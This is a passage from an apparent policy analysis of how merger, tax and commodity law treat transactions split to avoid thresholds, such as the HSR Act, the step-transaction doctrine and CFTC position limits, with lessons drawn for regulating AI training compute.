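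In the case of Canon and Toshiba, the companies delayed the notification but did not avoid it altogether. Toshiba was under financial pressure after irregularities in its accounts, and in March 2016 it agreed to sell its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems to Canon. It needed to record the proceeds before its financial year ended on 31 March, which left no time for a notification and a wait. The companies therefore arranged the sale as follows:

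1. Toshiba sold all of the subsidiary's voting shares to a newly created company, MS Holding, for $900.
2. Canon paid Toshiba about $6.1 billion for a single non-voting share and options to acquire ordinary voting shares later.
3. Canon notified the American agencies, received clearance and exercised its options in December 2016.
4. The subsidiary bought out MS Holding's shares for a price fixed in advance.

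Neither purchase in March formally required a notification, but the agencies argued that Canon had bought the subsidiary that month. Toshiba had already received the full price and given up all its rights. MS Holding could not lose money if the subsidiary did badly or gain much if it did well, so Canon bore the risks of an owner. In June 2019 Canon and Toshiba each agreed to pay $2.5 million. Together this was less than a tenth of 1% of the purchase price, a small cost for a company that urgently needs $6 billion.

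The latest episode involved Metsera, an American company developing obesity drugs. Pfizer had already agreed to buy it, notified the agencies on 8 October 2025 and received clearance by the end of the month, according to the law firm White & Case. On 30 October Metsera disclosed a rival offer of about $9.1 billion from the Danish company Novo Nordisk. Novo proposed to pay about $6.5 billion on signing, before any antitrust clearance. In return it would receive half of Metsera's equity as non-voting preferred stock, and Metsera would immediately pass the money on to its shareholders, according to Freshfields' *Navigating HSR and Corporate Law in Creative Deal Structuring*. The rest of the deal would follow later.

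On 4 November the FTC wrote to the companies' lawyers that completing the deal without first notifying the agencies "may violate" the HSR Act. BioPharma Dive quotes the agency's objection that significant rights, benefits and risks would pass to Novo before the review. The agency added that "Firms cannot evade HSR review by disaggregating an acquisition into multiple steps". A Novo spokesperson replied that the arrangement was consistent with antitrust law, according to TipRanks. Novo's bid collapsed within days. Koenig (2025), in *FTC Risks Help Push Metsera Back To Pfizer*, attributed the collapse to a better offer from Pfizer, two lawsuits and a call from the FTC, so it is hard to tell how much the agency's warning contributed.

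The FTC's warning came five days after Metsera disclosed the offer, before Novo had paid anything, whereas Beazer, Canon and Toshiba settled years after their deals. The FTC could act early because two companies were publicly competing for Metsera. An authority supervising AI training could rarely act this early, since developers do not usually announce how they plan to divide a training run.

All the penalty cases ended in settlements, so no judge ruled on how far Rule 801.90 extends. HSF Kramer's lawyers call the enforcement sporadic and say most people would agree that the agencies brought only clear cases.

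### The FTC staff's question about motive

After the Canon settlement, lawyers claimed that a deal with a legitimate overall purpose could not be a device for avoidance. FTC staff responded by asking whether the benefit that motivated the deal's form came from avoiding or delaying notification. Toshiba had a legitimate reason to want money quickly, since it might save the company from bankruptcy. But it could get the money by the end of March only by not waiting for clearance, so the benefit did come from avoiding or delaying notification. When companies choose a form because it saves tax, the benefit comes from the tax saving, even if the form also removes the need to notify.

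In September 2020 FTC staff put this as a "but for" test of whether the companies would have chosen the same form if they had not had to notify the agencies and wait. At the same time, the staff withdrew their 2003 advice that a special dividend could never count as a device for avoidance. A company about to be sold can pay out cash to its owners in this way and become too small for the size test. The staff now consider the circumstances of each payment. They also decline to tell companies in advance whether a particular deal would break Rule 801.90.

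An authority can often tell whether companies divided a deal to avoid notification by comparing it with the simplest alternative and asking what they gained by not choosing that alternative. This requires less evidence of intent than a prosecution for structuring cash transactions. Merger documents also help, because companies have to write down who will own what, and when, to make their agreement enforceable. The judgment is harder when the chosen structure both saves tax and lets the deal close sooner.

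In AI training, the staff's question would distinguish a developer that starts with half its chips because the rest have not arrived from one that splits a run to begin before an approval comes through. The first developer gains nothing from the threshold. The second may have an equally legitimate reason to hurry, but it benefits from splitting the run only because it avoids the wait for approval.

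Lawyers at HSF Kramer, a firm that advises companies on mergers, accept Rule 801.90 but want to limit it to sham arrangements. They argue that companies may price a deal just below the threshold specifically to avoid notification, because the buyer has not bought more than the threshold amount, whatever the companies intended. FTC staff agree, at least for shares bought on the open market.

The lawyers extend the argument to sales in two stages. Suppose a buyer agrees to acquire $200 million of new shares from a company. It buys $130 million of them immediately and notifies the agencies, then pays for and receives the other $70 million only after the agencies clear the deal. The buyer plans from the start to exceed the threshold, but does not do so before the review. Novo, by contrast, would have paid most of the price at the beginning.

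The lawyers apply the same reasoning to a new company in which two businesses hold 49% each and an unrelated investor holds 2%. Neither business controls the new company, so it may be able to make an acquisition of moderate size without notifying the agencies. The lawyers consider this lawful even if the two businesses chose the shares to avoid notification, provided they really intend to leave the investor its 2%. If the businesses had agreed to take over the 2% later, the agencies could invoke Rule 801.90, because the company would resemble Beazer's partnership.

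From the cases, HSF Kramer's lawyers derive several warning signs:

- someone buys as an agent, with no stake of its own except a fee;
- the buyer pays all or nearly all of the price before the notification;
- ownership moves again after clearance;
- the risk of loss or the chance of gain passes to the buyer early;
- the companies take several steps that would have required a notification if they had been one.

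These signs show whether the buyer already had the substance of the whole acquisition when it claimed to have only a part, and they do not depend on what anyone wrote about their motives. The same distinction would be useful for compute, because it would separate a developer that trains the full model in four runs from one that trains a smaller model to stay under a threshold.

### Nvidia and Groq

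On 24 December 2025 the chip company Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a startup that designs chips for inference (running trained AI models). Nvidia received a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, and Groq's chief executive, president and many of its engineers moved to Nvidia. Most reports put the price at about $20 billion, although The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* notes that Reuters reported roughly $17 billion. Either amount is more than a hundred times the notification threshold, but the companies did not notify the agencies.

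The companies had a legal basis for not filing a merger notification. The FTC office that administers the rules has long held that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset under the HSR Act, whatever it costs. The Act also does not cover hiring employees, even the most important ones. The licence and the hiring therefore each fall outside the Act, and combining them does not obviously change that.

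In a March 2026 letter to Nvidia's chief executive, Democratic senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that Nvidia had in effect acquired Groq without formally buying it. Other companies could still license Groq's technology, but the licence would be worth much less to them now that the people who improved the chips worked for Nvidia. The senators quoted Rule 801.90 and asked Nvidia whether it had chosen this form to avoid antitrust scrutiny. In February, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) had already asked the FTC and the Department of Justice to look into a series of similar deals by large technology companies.

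Nvidia replied that it "did not acquire Groq" and that Groq remained an independent business, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. HSF Kramer's lawyers defend the deal on similar grounds. The deal shows none of the signs from the earlier cases, because nobody held Groq's shares for Nvidia, no ownership was due to change after a review, and Nvidia did not pay early for something it would receive later. Even if the agencies treated the licence and the hiring as one step, that step would still consist of a licence and some new employees. Groq continued to run its cloud business and could license its designs to others.

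Both arguments are strong, but they address different questions. Nvidia could well lose on the staff's question about motive if internal documents showed that it chose a licence to avoid the wait. But the deal must also be, in substance, an acquisition of shares or assets. The price gives the senators some support on this point. Groq's last valuation before the deal was $7 billion, according to PitchBook figures in The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia’s licensing deal with Groq*. A buyer who pays more than twice a company's value for a licence that others can also obtain is probably getting more than the licence. However, the buyer may be getting Groq's employees, and the Act leaves companies free to hire them.

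The Department of Justice opened an investigation shortly after the announcement and sent Nvidia a formal demand for information, according to two anonymous sources. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* reported on the inquiry on 10 September 2026. The sources said that the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not undo the deal, and that it might still find no wrongdoing. Groq's later business makes a sham harder to prove, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was raising $350 million, with Nvidia planning to take part.

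HSF Kramer's lawyers concede that a licence could be non-exclusive in name only, for example if the startup dissolved after granting it. They also point out that the agencies can challenge a harmful deal under ordinary antitrust law even if it did not require notification. The FTC can also change what counts as an asset, as it did in 2013 when it began to require notification of certain pharmaceutical patent licences.

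A new definition would probably work better here than a broader reading of Rule 801.90. The agencies can use an anti-avoidance rule to treat a divided acquisition as one, but they cannot easily use it to cover a type of transaction that the legislature or the regulator left out. Similarly, if a compute rule counts only training, an anti-avoidance rule could not easily extend it to compute used afterwards.

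### Fixed time windows

Companies cannot always predict how an agency will judge their motives, but with a fixed time window they only need to check the dates of their acquisitions. The HSR Act's 180-day window for asset acquisitions is short by international standards.

Under Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation, the European Commission treats two or more purchases of businesses between the same buyer and seller within two years as one merger, dated to the last purchase. The EU thresholds are based on turnover, not price. Under the main one, at least two of the companies must each have an EU turnover of more than €250 million. If a large buyer acquires a division with €150 million of EU turnover, and a year later buys another with €130 million from the same seller, the Commission counts €280 million. It does so even if the seller hadn't planned the second sale when it made the first.

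Australia introduced compulsory merger notification on 1 January 2026, with a three-year rule for serial acquisitions. If a buyer acquired other businesses in the previous three years that sell the same products as the target or substitutes for them, it must add their turnover to the target's, even if the businesses had different sellers. For example, if a large chain of veterinary clinics buys three smaller chains, each with A$20 million of Australian turnover, from unrelated owners over two years, the third purchase brings the total to A$60 million. This exceeds the A$50 million threshold that applies when the buyer and target together have at least A$200 million of Australian turnover.

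| Rule | Period | Earlier purchases that count |
|---|---|---|
| HSR Act, shares | No limit | Shares in the same company or its subsidiaries that the buyer still holds |
| HSR Act, assets | 180 days | Assets from the same seller that the buyer still holds and did not have to notify |
| EU Merger Regulation | Two years | Businesses bought from the same seller |
| Australian merger law | Three years | Businesses with the same or substitutable products, from any seller |

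The agencies do not have to prove a company's purpose under any of these rules. Honest companies also benefit, because they can work out in advance whether they must notify and need not fear that an official will misread their reasons. The drawback is that some must notify a small purchase that has no real connection with an earlier one. This is tolerable in merger control, where notifying usually means paying a fee and waiting some weeks.

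A fixed window also lets a buyer avoid the rule by waiting. Under the American rule, a buyer can sign for the second batch of assets on day 181. If the two companies had agreed on both batches from the beginning, the agencies could still try to invoke Rule 801.90, but they would need evidence of that agreement. Longer windows discourage waiting, but they do not help when the deals are not of the kind the rule adds together. The EU's two-year rule would not cover the purchases of the three veterinary chains, because the sellers are different, and the Australian rule would not cover a buyer that combined clinics with laboratories and a pet-food company.

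How long a window needs to be depends on how much a company loses by waiting for it to end. A factory is worth about as much after six months, so a buyer may be willing to wait. If a developer paused for two years between training runs, its model would probably fall far behind its competitors' models. But if the rule added up only runs by the same company, the developer might avoid the pause by having another company continue the training.

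The HSR rule for shares counts those a buyer already holds, no matter when it bought them, because they still give it votes. Earlier training also has a lasting effect on a model, so an authority could count compute across the whole model lineage, however long the developer paused between runs. The authority would need reliable records of the earlier runs, though. Brokers and share registers keep records of shareholdings, but records of training may exist only in the files of the developer and its cloud providers.

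## Tax law: when separate steps count as one transaction

American merger law has a written anti-avoidance rule, Rule 801.90. In income tax, judges developed a similar power themselves, called the step-transaction doctrine. A court may treat a series of formally separate steps as one transaction and tax it as a whole. Dividing a transaction is not a crime in itself, and the usual consequence when a court combines the steps is a larger tax bill.

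Tax law has many thresholds that give people a reason to divide transactions. For example, an owner who puts property into a new company pays no tax on the transfer if he controls at least 80% of the company afterwards. In an example from Grossberg (2018), *Attacking Tax Shelters*, George owns property that cost him $10 and is now worth $100. He transfers it to a new company in return for all 100 of its shares, and ten days later sells 40 of the shares to Isabella for $40. If a court keeps the steps separate, the transfer is tax-free and George owes tax only on his $36 gain from the sale. If the court treats them as one transaction, George has only 60% of the company after the transfer, so he owes tax on the full $90 gain.

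### From Gregory v. Helvering to a general doctrine

The doctrine goes back to *Gregory v. Helvering*, a 1935 Supreme Court case. Evelyn Gregory's company owned shares in another company, and she wanted to sell them and keep the proceeds. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead, it moved them into a newly created company, which passed them to her and dissolved within days. She claimed that this was a corporate reorganisation, which the tax code exempted from the dividend tax.

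The steps matched the wording of the statute, but the Supreme Court ruled against her because the new company had no business purpose and served only to transfer the shares. The Court disregarded her wish to pay less tax, which was lawful, and looked at what had actually happened. Judge Learned Hand had reached the same result in the appeals court, writing that people may arrange their affairs to keep their taxes low, but that Congress had meant the exception for companies that reorganise for business reasons.

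Ten years later, in *Commissioner v. Court Holding Co.*, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a sale. A married couple owned a company whose only asset was an apartment building. They had agreed orally that the company would sell the building to its tenants, but the company's lawyer then realised that the sale would result in a large corporate tax. The company instead gave the building to the couple and liquidated, and the couple sold it to the same tenants. They deducted from the price the $1,000 that the tenants had already paid the company. The Court held that the company had made the sale.

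### The three tests

Neither decision explained exactly when a court should join steps. Lower courts developed three tests, which the U.S. Tax Court summarised in *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987). The Tax Court repeated the summary in *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* (2010), reproduced by GiftLaw, and added that meeting any one test is enough to join the steps.

The narrowest test is the binding-commitment test, from the Supreme Court's decision in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). Whoever wants to join the steps must prove that a binding commitment to take the later ones already existed at the time of the first. *Gordon* concerned transfers of shares over several years, and the Court refused to join them because there was no such commitment. A taxpayer can escape this test by keeping the later steps optional. The IRS accepts, in a paper quoted in The Tax Adviser's *A walk through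 the step-transaction doctrine* (2021), that even one moment without a binding obligation is enough for the test to fail. Courts seldom use the test, and mainly for steps far apart in time.

Under the interdependence test, a court asks whether one step "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series". The leading example is *Security Industrial Insurance Co. v. United States* (1983). An insurer's controlling shareholder used a holding company to buy two rival insurers with borrowed money, liquidate them and move their policies to his own insurer. The holding company could repay the bank only with money from the later steps, so buying the rivals made no sense without them. To have the steps treated separately under this test, a taxpayer needs a good economic reason for each step that would still hold if the others never happened.

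The end-result test is the broadest. A court joins the steps if they were parts of a single transaction that the taxpayer intended from the outset. *King Enterprises v. United States* (1969) concerned the juice company Minute Maid, which bought the coffee producer Tenco from its 11 shareholders in September 1959 for cash, promissory notes and Minute Maid shares. It merged Tenco into itself the following spring. King Enterprises, one of the sellers, asked the court to join the purchase and the merger, because together they qualified as a tax-free reorganisation. The IRS wanted to keep them separate. The court sided with King Enterprises. No witness had testified that the sellers knew about the merger when they sold, but it followed so soon after the purchase that the court inferred a plan.

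A taxpayer can avoid the end-result test by showing that the parties had no understanding about the later steps, or did not yet know what form the deal would take. In *Weikel v. Commissioner* (1986), a man formed a company and later exchanged its shares for shares in a listed company. The Tax Court treated the two steps as separate because negotiations were still going on when he formed his company.

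Under the end-result test, a court asks only whether the taxpayer planned the steps to reach a particular result. The taxpayer need not have intended to escape a rule, as the cash structuring offence requires. A plan to reach a result is usually easier to prove than an intent to escape a rule, because people write down their business plans and use them to raise money.

### An example: an estate sold in three stages

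Suppose a tax applies to any sale of land for more than $10 million. An owner sells an estate to one buyer in three plots for $4 million each, in January 2026, January 2027 and January 2028. No single sale reaches the threshold, but together they total $12 million.

| Facts in January 2026 | Binding commitment? | Interdependence? | End result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer signs a contract for all three plots; each is a working farm | Yes | No | Yes |
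| The buyer signs for one plot and takes options on the others; both sides plan to transfer the whole estate; each plot is a working farm | No | No | Yes |
| The buyer has the same options and needs all three plots for an airfield, but the owner does not know this | No | Probably | Probably not |
| The buyer has the same options but may not be able to pay for the other plots; each is a working farm and there is no understanding about further sales | No | No | No |

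The tax is due in the first two cases and probably in the third, because meeting one test is enough. In the second case, changing a contract into options defeats the binding-commitment test but not the end-result test. In the third, the buyer has no use for one plot without the others, but the parties never agreed on a common result. A court that followed *King Enterprises* closely might still find that the end-result test applied. The fourth case closely resembles the land sale in *Klauer*.

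### Klauer: parcels sold under successive options

The Klauer family's company owned land near Taos, New Mexico. The Trust for Public Land, a conservation charity, wanted to buy 2,581 acres of it and transfer them to the federal government. The charity depended on annual grants from Congress, so it could not commit to the whole purchase. In January 2001 it paid the company $10,000 for options on three parcels. It could buy each parcel only after buying the one before it.

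The charity kept looking for money, and the parties amended the agreement four times to fit the funding it found. By March 2003 the charity had bought all the land in six pieces for $15 million.

The dispute arose because the company sold some of the pieces below their appraised value. In March 2002, for example, it sold a parcel valued at $5.721 million for $4.5 million. The company treated the difference of about $1.2 million as a charitable gift, and its shareholders deducted their shares from their taxable income. The IRS argued that the company had really sold all the land on the day it signed the options. Both sides agreed that the land was worth $15 million that day, which was also the total price, so under the IRS's view there was no gift.

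The Tax Court applied all three tests in 2010 and refused to join the sales under any of them:

- **Binding commitment:** the charity never had to use an option, and using one did not oblige it to use the next.
- **End result:** the parties had no understanding, express or implied, that the charity would buy everything.
- **Interdependence:** buying some of the land would not have been fruitless without the rest.

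The IRS had evidence of a common aim. The family wanted to protect the land from developers, the charity wanted all of it, and the agreement itself described a purchase in three phases. But the parties had also prepared for the purchases to stop. The company insisted that the first parcel lie on the edge of the property, so that the company would still own the interior if the charity bought no more. This was good evidence that the uncertainty was real, because the company negotiated it before any dispute with the IRS.

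Hoping to finish a project therefore differs from having arranged to finish it. An authority applying this reasoning to successive training runs would have to distinguish a developer that had secured the money and chips for every run from one that would continue only if it found another investor.

### Associated Wholesale Grocers: a sale and an immediate repurchase

In 1991 the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, treated two steps as one transaction in a case about supermarkets. Its opinion appears in Tax Notes' *Tenth Circuit Applies Step Transaction Doctrine to Liquidation of Subsidiary* (1991). Associated Wholesale Grocers owned, through a subsidiary, 99.97% of a holding company called Weston. The group had paid about $11.7 million for its Weston shares, but Weston's assets were by then worth about $9.4 million, and the group wanted to claim the $2.35 million loss. It could not do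 this by simply liquidating Weston, because a parent cannot claim a loss when it liquidates a subsidiary in which it owns at least 80%.

Thomas Elder, who managed one of Weston's stores, wanted to buy that store. The group used his offer to arrange two steps, both of which took place on 23 December 1980:

1. Weston merged into Elder's new company, which paid $300,000 in cash and a promissory note for about $9 million.
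2. Immediately afterwards, the group bought back everything except Elder's store, for the amount of the note plus the cash that Weston's few minority shareholders had received.

The group argued that it no longer owned 80% of Weston when it received the assets in the second step, because it had given up its shares in the first. The Tenth Circuit disagreed because the second step undid nearly everything in the first. In substance, Elder had bought one store for $300,000 and the group had liquidated Weston, so the group could not claim the loss.

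The contracts provided most of the evidence. The merger agreement ended automatically if the parties cancelled the repurchase agreement. The repurchase agreement identified the assets, worth more than $9 million, only as whatever Elder's company acquired in the merger. It also set when the merger would take effect. The court found these terms more than enough to satisfy the interdependence test, without any evidence of private motives.

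The court declined to use the end-result test. An earlier decision, *Granite Trust Co. v. United States* (1956), had established that a company may deliberately arrange its affairs to avoid this rule. Granite Trust had sold and given away some of a subsidiary's shares so that it could claim a loss, and the court allowed the loss because the company had really parted with the shares. If a buyer had gone bankrupt the next day, the shares would have gone to the buyer's creditors. Associated Wholesale Grocers also wanted to avoid the rule, but it had arranged to get its property back.

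### The economic substance doctrine and Liberty Global

The step-transaction doctrine determines what transaction took place, while courts use a related doctrine, economic substance, to decide whether a transaction counts for tax purposes. Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), the transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it. Effects on federal income tax do not count toward either condition. If the transaction fails either one, the taxpayer loses the tax benefit.

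The three land sales in the example would easily pass the economic substance test, since the owner gives up land and receives $12 million for it. A court could still join them under the step-transaction doctrine and apply the tax. Courts sometimes use both doctrines, first joining the steps and then asking whether the combined transaction has economic substance.

The Tenth Circuit case *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) shows how the newer statute can apply to a divided transaction. The taxpayer was the American part of a British telecommunications group. In 2018 it wanted to sell its interest in a Belgian company to its British parent without paying tax on a gain of about $2.4 billion. Its advisers designed a four-step plan called Project Soy. The first three steps were internal changes that created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings in the Belgian company, and the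 fourth was the sale. Under the tax law of 2017, the taxpayer could treat its gain as a dividend up to the amount of those earnings, and then deduct that dividend. The earnings escaped tax because of a mismatch in the 2017 law's year-end rules.

Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps had not meaningfully changed its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine did not apply, because steps such as forming a company or choosing its tax classification were basic business transactions.

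The court rejected this argument in April 2026 by two to one. It held that the doctrine was relevant because Liberty Global had used the technical rules to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. According to Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine*, the court judged the plan as an integrated whole, whether or not some of its steps were ordinary. The ruling prevented the company from defending each step in isolation, as the step-transaction doctrine would, although the court did not rule on that doctrine.

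Judges disagree about how to read the statute. It covers transactions to which the doctrine "is relevant", and requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never passed the statute. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025), the Tax Court held that judges should first use earlier decisions to decide whether the doctrine is relevant, and only then apply the two conditions. This did not help Patel, who had claimed deductions for payments to a small affiliated insurer, because courts had already applied the doctrine to sham insurance of this kind, according to the accounting firm RSM.

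In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the Liberty Global case (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). Judge Eid, joined by two other judges, dissented and preferred the approach in *Patel*. She argued that a test based on what Congress intended leaves too much to courts and the government and gives taxpayers too little clarity.

### Limits of the doctrine

Courts combine steps that took place and disregard steps that the taxpayer has undone, but they are reluctant to invent steps. The IRS generally cannot reorder the steps either. In *Esmark v. Commissioner* (1988), the company had an overall plan and had structured the deal largely to reduce tax. The Tax Court still accepted the steps as they occurred, because each had permanent economic consequences and the IRS's version would have required other steps that never took place.

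A court may join the steps even if the taxpayer had a genuine business purpose for them. Associated Wholesale Grocers said it arranged the merger to buy out Weston's minority shareholders. The Tenth Circuit doubted this, since those shareholders held only 97 of almost 330,000 shares, but it also ruled that it could have joined the steps even if the purpose were valid. In *True v. United States* (1999), a family that owned both ranches and oil companies said one of the oil companies had bought ranch land because that company had more cash available. The same court still joined the steps, noting that the oil companies were not in the ranching business.

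This rule is harsher than the FTC staff's approach to mergers, under which a tax saving can explain why companies chose a particular form. Under the interdependence test, an authority might likewise add together stages of training that a developer had separated for ordinary reasons. That is acceptable for measuring a model's total compute, but it would be unfair if the authority also treated the result as proof of evasion.

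The doctrine has no fixed time window. Grossberg cites cases in which courts combined events five years apart and treated events 30 minutes apart as separate. A taxpayer therefore cannot be sure that any length of wait is enough to escape the doctrine, whereas under merger law a buyer of assets can escape simply by waiting.

A court ruling can also come many years after the transaction. Associated Wholesale Grocers carried out its two steps in 1980 and lost its appeal in 1991, and the ruling on Liberty Global's 2018 plan came in 2026. Such a delay is tolerable in tax because the government can still collect the money with interest, but it would be far too long for a cap on training compute.

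### The debate over more objective tests

Many tax scholars consider the tests unpredictable, and the IRS's own rulings support that view. *Characterizing multistep transactions* (The Tax Adviser, 2020) compares two rulings in which a company took over a target through a temporary subsidiary, paying in shares and some cash. In the 2001 ruling, the target then merged into its new parent, while in the 2008 ruling, the parent liquidated the target. The owners, assets and legal relationships ended up in the same position, but the first takeover was tax-free and the second was taxable. The IRS gave great weight to legal form, even though the doctrine it was applying is meant to look beyond form.

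Most of the criticism concerns the end-result test. Kwall and Maynard, two scholars whose work Grossberg reviews, object that *King Enterprises* allowed one party's later decision to change the tax of another party that may not have known about it. The government also got the worse tax result from each party, because King Enterprises received the tax-free treatment of a reorganisation while Minute Maid received the advantages of a taxable purchase.

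Another critic, Stephen Bowen, would abolish the end-result test and join steps only if a binding commitment or economic pressure compelled the later ones. Grossberg considers this too narrow, citing *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (1982). McDonald's wanted to pay for a group of restaurants in shares, for accounting reasons, but the owners wanted cash. The owners accepted shares in April 1973 with a right to have them registered for public sale, and sold almost all of them that autumn. Nothing compelled them to sell, so Bowen's rule would probably have treated the exchange and the sale as separate. The appeals court joined the steps under all three tests. It held that the registration right satisfied even the binding-commitment test because it made a prompt sale extremely likely.

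Grossberg proposes two new tests. For unrelated parties, a court would borrow from contract law and ask whether their documents and conduct showed a shared intention to combine the steps. For related parties, such as companies with the same owner, it would ask whether unrelated parties under similar economic constraints would have used a similar series of steps. Grossberg treats related parties differently because they can easily disguise their intentions and may not need a written agreement.

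Under the first of these tests, the airfield buyer's purchases in the estate example would count as separate transactions, because the owner did not share the plan. The second test could be useful for compute if companies with the same owner took turns training a model, because an authority could ask whether independent developers would have divided the work in the same way. But the authority would need examples of normal practice for comparison, and few developers train very large models.

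Other scholars and judges want to keep the doctrine broad. Karen Brown argues that courts have been too hesitant to join steps when a taxpayer cites a business purpose, and that they should ask whether the result defeats the statute's purpose. The court in *King Enterprises* warned that the doctrine would be "a dead letter" if it covered only steps the parties had bound themselves to take. In *CNT Investors v. Commissioner* (2015), the Tax Court accepted that clear rules help taxpayers know in advance what they owe, but added that a code so complex inevitably allows people to follow every rule and still obtain results Congress never contemplated.

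The McDonald's case offers some evidence that planners take advantage of narrow rules. The Tax Court at first treated the steps as separate, partly because the owners had no legal duty to sell their shares. Tax advisers were advertising the opportunities this decision created before the appeals court reversed it.

Advisers also plan around flexible tests. The Tax Adviser's 2021 guide recommends giving each step its own purpose and economic risk, and avoiding any advance agreement on the final result. Following this advice is riskier than waiting until day 181, because a seller who really leaves the later sales open may never complete them. The Klauers' company could have been left with most of its land unsold. The flexible standard therefore deters people who want the certainty of one large transaction and the tax treatment of several small ones.

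Some of the burden falls on honest taxpayers. The Klauers had to prove in the Tax Court that the IRS was wrong, and they didn't learn until 2010 that their deductions for 2001 were valid.

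## Commodity position limits: counting holdings across people and companies

The law limits how much of a commodity traders may hold at any moment, so a commodity regulator has less time to act than a tax court, which can treat the steps of a plan as one transaction years later.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell a fixed quantity of a commodity at a set price on a later date. One soybean contract, for example, covers 5,000 bushels. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long" and gains if the price rises, while one who has agreed to sell is "short" and gains if it falls. A position limit caps how many contracts one trader may hold in either direction. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sets the U.S. federal limits. Congress gave the agency this task because it regarded sudden price changes caused by excessive speculation as a burden on interstate commerce, according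 to the CFTC's *Position Limits and the Hedge Exemption, Brief Legislative History*.

The current rules, in the eCFR's *Part 150—Limits on Positions*, forbid anyone to "hold or control" more than the limit. Separate limits apply to the spot month (roughly the last days before delivery), any other single month, and all months combined.

Position limits forbid traders from exceeding them, unlike the thresholds for cash reports and merger notifications. This makes them the closest legal parallel to a cap on training compute, with one difference. A trader who holds 12,000 contracts when the limit is 10,000 can comply again by selling 2,000, but a developer cannot undo training compute it has already used.

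The limits apply only to speculation. A merchant that stores wheat can exceed the limit when it sells futures to protect itself against a fall in the price. If the CFTC doesn't already recognise that kind of hedge, the merchant normally needs approval in advance. If the need is sudden and unforeseen, the merchant can apply up to five business days after exceeding the limit.

Outside the spot month, exchanges can use position accountability instead of a fixed limit for some contracts that have no federal limit. A trader above the accountability level must give the exchange information on request, and must stop adding to the position or reduce it if the exchange says so. This is stricter than a reporting trigger but milder than a cap. A compute regulator could use a similar rule to pause a project without prohibiting everything above a fixed size.

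### Whose contracts count

Section 150.4 of the regulations contains the aggregation rule. To find a trader's total, the CFTC adds three kinds of position to the contracts in the trader's own name:

1. **Control.** The trader must count every account whose trading they control, directly or indirectly, even if the money belongs to someone else.
2. **Ownership.** The trader must count every account in which they have an ownership or equity interest of 10% or more, even if someone else makes the decisions. All of the account's contracts count, not only the trader's share of them.
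3. **Agreement.** People who trade under an express or implied agreement count as one person.

The third step also covers ownership stakes. If two investors each own 6% of a company and act together, they count as one investor with 12% and must include the company's contracts in their total.

The 10% ownership test is much stricter than the 50% test that merger law uses to identify an ultimate parent entity. The CFTC has used this threshold since 1979. It explains in *Aggregation of Positions* (2016), which introduced the present rule, that an owner with a stake below 10% is unlikely to control the trading or to build up a large position through many accounts.

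An investor could still try to avoid the limit by holding stakes below 10% in many funds that all trade in the same way. A separate provision therefore requires anyone with positions in several accounts that follow substantially identical strategies to add up their proportional share of those positions. Suppose an investor owns 8% of each of 20 such funds, and each fund holds 9,000 contracts. The investor's share is 720 contracts per fund, or 14,400 in total, which is over a limit of 10,000.

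Traders also cannot avoid the limits by using different instruments or markets. They must convert options and certain swaps into the equivalent number of futures, and include contracts on a foreign exchange if these settle against an American price and traders in the United States have direct access to the exchange.

The basic rule applies regardless of the trader's motive, which matters only for certain contracts and exemptions. For example, a contract based on an index of several commodities does not normally count toward the limit, but it does if the trader uses it to wilfully evade the limit. A trader who uses the hedging exemption to wilfully evade the limit loses the exemption.

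### An example: three companies with 4,000 contracts each

Suppose the limit is 10,000 contracts and three companies each hold 4,000, speculating that the price of the same commodity will rise. Their strategies otherwise differ, and no exemption applies.

| Relationship between the companies | Total to compare with 10,000 | Over the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One investor owns all three | 12,000 | Yes |
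| One investor owns 10% of each | 12,000 | Yes |
| One investor owns 9% of each and does not control their trading | 4,000 for each company | No |
| They have different owners but have agreed to buy together | 12,000 | Yes |
| They have different owners and no agreement, but all bought after reading the same harvest forecast | 4,000 for each company | No |
| One investor owns all three, and one of them is short 4,000 instead of long | 4,000 | No |

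In the last case the short position cancels one of the long ones, because the limit applies to the net total.

The companies that agreed to buy together break the limit, but the companies that read the same forecast do not, even though both groups hold exactly the same contracts. The CFTC reasons that the power to distort a price comes from control over trading, and three companies that decide separately may well sell at different times. To enforce the rule, however, the CFTC has to distinguish an unspoken agreement from a shared opinion.

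### CFTC v. Hunt

The leading case on this question is *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Nelson Bunker Hunt et al*. Judge Swygert (1979) wrote the opinion for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago. The case concerned soybeans, for which the limit at the time was 3 million bushels per person. Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brother William Herbert Hunt, the chief officers of the Hunt Energy Corporation, entered the market in mid-1976, and by August each held 3 million bushels.

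The brothers bought almost identical quantities at almost identical times. Over about six weeks in early 1977, each made eight transactions on the same days as the other, through the same broker and at virtually the same prices. An employee of their company prepared statements showing their combined holdings, profits and losses.

After both brothers reached the limit, the buying spread to their children. On 25 February, Nelson Bunker Hunt ordered 750,000 bushels in the name of his son Houston. On 3 March he ordered another 750,000, split equally among accounts he had opened for his three daughters. The children had no part in these first orders and did not have enough money in their bank accounts to pay for them, so he transferred the money from his own account, interest-free. William Herbert Hunt and his wife transferred their interests in a family company to their three sons. Within a week,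 one of the sons was buying soybeans for himself and through that company, partly with money from his father.

By 14 April 1977 the family had contracts to buy more than 23 million bushels of the old crop. The brothers had offset some of these by selling contracts for the next crop. Two weeks later the CFTC sued seven family members and the company. The court considered the family well over the limit despite these sales.

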